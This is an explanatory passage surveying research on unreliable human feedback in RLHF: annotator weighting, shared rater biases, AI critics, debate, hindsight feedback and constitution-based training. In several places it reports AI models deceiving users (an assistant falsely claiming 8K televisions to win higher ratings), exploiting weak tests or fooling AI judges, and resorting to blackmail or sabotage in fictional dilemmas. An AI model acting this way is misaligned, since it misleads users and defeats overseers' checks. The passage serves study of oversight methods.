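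Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using three methods that learn directly from preference pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models without RGPO, on labels that counted every annotator equally. AI judges compared the models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models. The models trained with RGPO did better than those trained without it in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin.

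Many of the gains were modest. When Llama 3 was trained on MultiPref data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common training method, RGPO raised its length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% and its win rate on a set of hard prompts from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with SimPO, a training method that did very badly on HelpSteer2's disputed pairs. There, RGPO raised Llama 3's unadjusted win rate from 12.3% to 25.6%, which was still below the model's 31.6% before any of this training.

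Most of the benefit seems to come from the re-estimated labels. When the researchers kept the agreement weights but counted annotators equally, the gains over standard DPO almost disappeared. But re-estimating the labels also removes many more pairs, because RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref as ties, up from 12%. Dropping the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about gave a smaller improvement, so removing doubtful pairs may explain some of the gain but probably not all.

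It is also unclear how well RGPO identifies careful annotators. HelpSteer2 doesn't show who gave each rating, so the researchers treated all ratings at the same position in the list as coming from one annotator. MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators, but most of those with the lowest reliability scores had labelled too few pairs for a good estimate of their reliability.

### Errors that most raters share

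RGPO estimates annotators' reliability by comparing them with one another, so it cannot detect errors they share. If four out of five annotators choose flattery whenever a user is wrong, and the fifth always chooses the correction, RGPO will treat flattery as the better answer and lower the fifth annotator's reliability score. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes related models that go further and reverse the votes of an annotator who systematically disagrees with the rest. This is a good defence against a saboteur, but a careful annotator among four biased ones can show the same pattern of disagreement.

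The consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend can also miss bias, since a person can be biased in the same way every time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that annotation conditions can shift many raters' judgements in the same direction.

Predicting annotators' choices more accurately doesn't correct unreliable feedback either, because a reward model that better predicts biased choices also reproduces the bias more accurately. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models extra information about each answer in HH-RLHF, such as its length and whether it was a refusal. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' ability to tell the answers annotators chose from those they rejected rose from under 0.74 to as much as 0.84.

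A developer needs evidence other than annotators' votes to find an error that the annotators share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels when annotators favour fluent wrong answers, and regular calibration tasks when their standards drift.

### Allowing for what raters can't judge

A developer who knows that annotators can't check a medical claim could simply learn less from their votes on it. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper from 2024, proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. The simplest adjustment of this kind multiplies the score gap by a factor c:

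$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When c is 1, this is the usual formula. When c is 0.2, a score gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 55% chance of being preferred instead of 73%. When c is 0, the chance is 50% whatever the gap, so the reward model learns nothing from the vote.

The workshop paper reports that its adjustment produced reward models that put more weight on factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods. The developer still has to decide what annotators can judge, because the annotators' choices alone can't settle that, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. A factor like c also deals only with ignorance. If annotators like flattery, shrinking the gap makes their votes weaker evidence but doesn't change which answer the votes favour.

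Another option is to use weak feedback for an easier task, such as improving the example answers that a model learns to imitate. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this by using small language models and people short of time to imitate unreliable supervision. It found that improving the examples was more useful than training the model on preferences.

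### AI-written critiques

An annotator who can't find an error may recognise it when someone points it out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. Contractors had inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded them, so the researchers knew which bugs a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though they typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

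CriticGPT also raised more false alarms than contractors working without it, including quibbles and bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than contractors working without it. Longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more that didn't exist.

The researchers then tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes the critiques look somewhat more effective than they were, because the 24% apparently covers only answers that CriticGPT had singled out. About three-quarters of its complaints about these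 answers apparently weren't serious, or didn't persuade the contractor.

Newer models can find a large share of planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and Litvak had created the other seven by deleting information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, but *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) counted them for 20 papers on computer architecture. The AI reviewer recovered most of the points that human reviewers had made and added between 4 and 54 others per paper, which were counted as false alarms. It tended to add more on papers where it recovered more of the human points. Some of the additions may be real problems that the human reviewers overlooked, so the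 count probably overstates the false alarms.

### Whether help makes raters more accurate

A critic that finds errors improves feedback only if raters can tell its valid criticisms from its invalid ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. People recruited online judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, or 80.6% by majority vote. An AI system that searched the web judged 87.7% correctly.

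The AI system was less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It was right about 60.5% of them, while the human majority was right about 71.3%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people nine kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences. Overall accuracy improved significantly only when people saw the AI system's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI system's verdict was right, raters with this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not detectably reduce accuracy. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were correct 84–86% of the time when the verdict was right, but were less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

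Combined accuracy reached 91.3% when raters had evidence to help them. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because the researchers ran this test later and let earlier participants take part again. In a further round with more experienced raters, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence did not help these raters significantly, and showing them the AI system's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

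Experts have trouble using AI verdicts too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a correct assessment (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which 13.8% of survey respondents said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't.

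In a debate, raters hear the case against an answer as well as the case for it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers designed the test so that about half the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single AI adviser that argued for the right claim in some sessions and the wrong one in others, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

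Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but judges still chose the wrong claim about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In groups that used weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Jain and colleagues tested a simpler version in which raters saw two AI write-ups with opposite verdicts. These raters did no better than unaided raters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of oversight methods across four games, in which every method, including debate, worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

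### Feedback after the consequences

Better checking doesn't help if the rater has to predict how advice will turn out. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback given after the outcome instead. In the main test, a shopping assistant knew the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

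The researchers first trained models on feedback given straight after the conversation. A separate model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer and supplied all the training feedback. Satisfaction rose during training while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero. One model learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. In the hindsight version, the customer made a decision and learned whether the purchase met the requirement before judging the assistant. False claims about a product could still lead to a sale, but they no longer improved the rating.

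Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained assistants.

| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

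The immediate ratings were almost useless for telling which assistant was better. On average, customers of the first assistant would have been better off buying nothing, yet they were as satisfied as the other assistant's customers until they learned what they had bought. People can evidently correct their ratings when they are shown the result.

But a shopping test is an unusually favourable case, because the simulator could look up whether a product had the feature and participants had been told exactly what to want. A simulator has no such record to check when someone asks whether to leave their partner. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator are less dangerous than errors in the customer's expectations, because the assistant can't influence the simulator by exaggerating. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that a supplement will cure a cold, training would still reward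 the assistant for recommending it.

### Teaching people to answer in the expected way

A developer can also keep the formula and change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways to do this, using a simple game in which a delivery car loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values, then chose between pairs of routes. The researchers tried to get some participants to choose by the points a route earned, and others by how good its decisions were.

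Displaying the relevant number beside each route had a strong effect in groups of about 40 people. This shows that people's choices can move towards either theory, but a developer who already knew the numbers wouldn't need feedback. Teaching people to calculate the numbers themselves also worked, in groups of ten. In a separate experiment, groups of ten trained on the delivery game and then judged routes in a different game with a spaceship. People trained to add up points also shifted towards doing so in the new game. People trained to assess decisions showed no shift towards that theory and reported more difficulty concentrating.

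Rewording the question was the easiest method and had the weakest effect. Asking nine people which path had "better immediate outcomes" produced a small but significant shift towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decisions produced no significant shift. In a version of the game with random events, one new wording moved people towards a theory the researchers hadn't been aiming for.

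The system usually learned the right goal more successfully when people's choices fit the formula more closely. In one exception, people who had learned to add up points made choices that matched the points theory better, but the system learned worse goals from those choices than from untrained people's. The researchers attribute this to a mathematical ambiguity in what the system can infer from such choices.

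All the participants applied values the researchers gave them, so the experiment doesn't show that training helps people express their own values. The theories it compares also make similar predictions for single chatbot answers, which is where developers mostly use preference data. The lesson about influence may still apply, though. The paper cites other experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

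### Replacing raters with AI judges

An AI judge replaces people in individual comparisons, but it learned what a good answer looks like from human writing, earlier human feedback and its developer's instructions. Developers also need people to check whether it works. Jain and colleagues, for example, reported 87.7% agreement between their AI system and labels from high-quality human raters.

AI judges don't respond to help the way people do. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite significant. Both models had far more knowledge of the topics than the human judges did, so they had less to gain. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve a group's accuracy. When all the judges in a group were alike, a minority with the right answer switched to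 the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one.

Wu found that some AI judges also accept a false account of their own choice. During training, models can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, just as they exploit a reward model's. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge made models better at mathematics but also taught them to fool the judge. In another 2026 experiment, training through debate led to less of this exploitation than training with ordinary AI feedback.

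### Training on written principles

A developer can write down what good behaviour is and teach a model the reasons for it, instead of asking a judge which answer is better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic tested this on older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these dilemmas on average.

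Anthropic first trained the model on about 10,000 examples, checked by an AI judge, in which an assistant declined similar opportunities to misbehave. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Choosing examples with Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well, and the researchers think this model judged conduct poorly in such situations. When the examples included ethical reasoning as well as the right action, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

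Training a model on near-copies of a test can hide a problem without solving it. Anthropic found that such training did little to improve behaviour in its wider audits. The company had more success with conversations in which the assistant uses Claude's constitution to advise a user facing a dilemma. Training on these reduced misbehaviour about as much as training on the best test-like examples, with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

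These methods need far fewer human judgements, but the remaining ones matter a great deal. People at Anthropic decided what to put in the constitution and which behaviour counts as a failure. Claude then wrote the dilemmas and the advice, and revised each answer to fit the constitution. Misbehaviour was about 1% with that revision and 19% without it, so the result depends heavily on how well Claude interprets the text. If Claude misread a principle, it would teach the next model the same misreading.

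The experiments also concern serious misconduct, which most people would judge the same way. A constitution can include a rule against flattering users, but someone still has to judge whether a particular answer is flattering or a summary is useful.

### Rewards that a program can check

Fatigue and flattery don't affect a program that runs code or compares an answer with a known solution. But people still choose the tasks and write the tests, and the reward covers only what the tests check. In Wen and colleagues' study, a programming model exploited this limit when its reward depended on only the two easiest tests. More thorough tests would have left it less room to do so. A model can also learn to act on what it predicts an automated grader will reward, as o3 did in Højmark and colleagues' study.

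Formal proofs come closest to removing human error. A proof checker can confirm every step of an argument, so a model gains nothing by making a false step sound plausible. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Nobody has a comparable check for advice about a quarrel or a cover letter.

### Tests on people and tests in simulation

People took part in tests of most of these remedies, but at different stages.

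| Remedy | What people did | What the tests simulated or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting annotators by reliability | Supplied the votes used in training | AI judges assessed the trained models |
| AI critiques, evidence and debate | Judged answers or claims with help | The researchers trained no chatbot on the resulting judgements |
| Hindsight feedback | Used the finished shopping assistants | An AI model supplied the training feedback and played the customer |
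| Training raters and rewording questions | Chose between routes in simple games | The system that learned from them was a simulated vehicle |
| Written principles | Wrote the constitution | AI models wrote the training examples, and the test dilemmas were fictional |

None of these experiments tested the whole process of collecting the improved feedback from people, training a chatbot on it, and checking whether the chatbot then gives other people better help.
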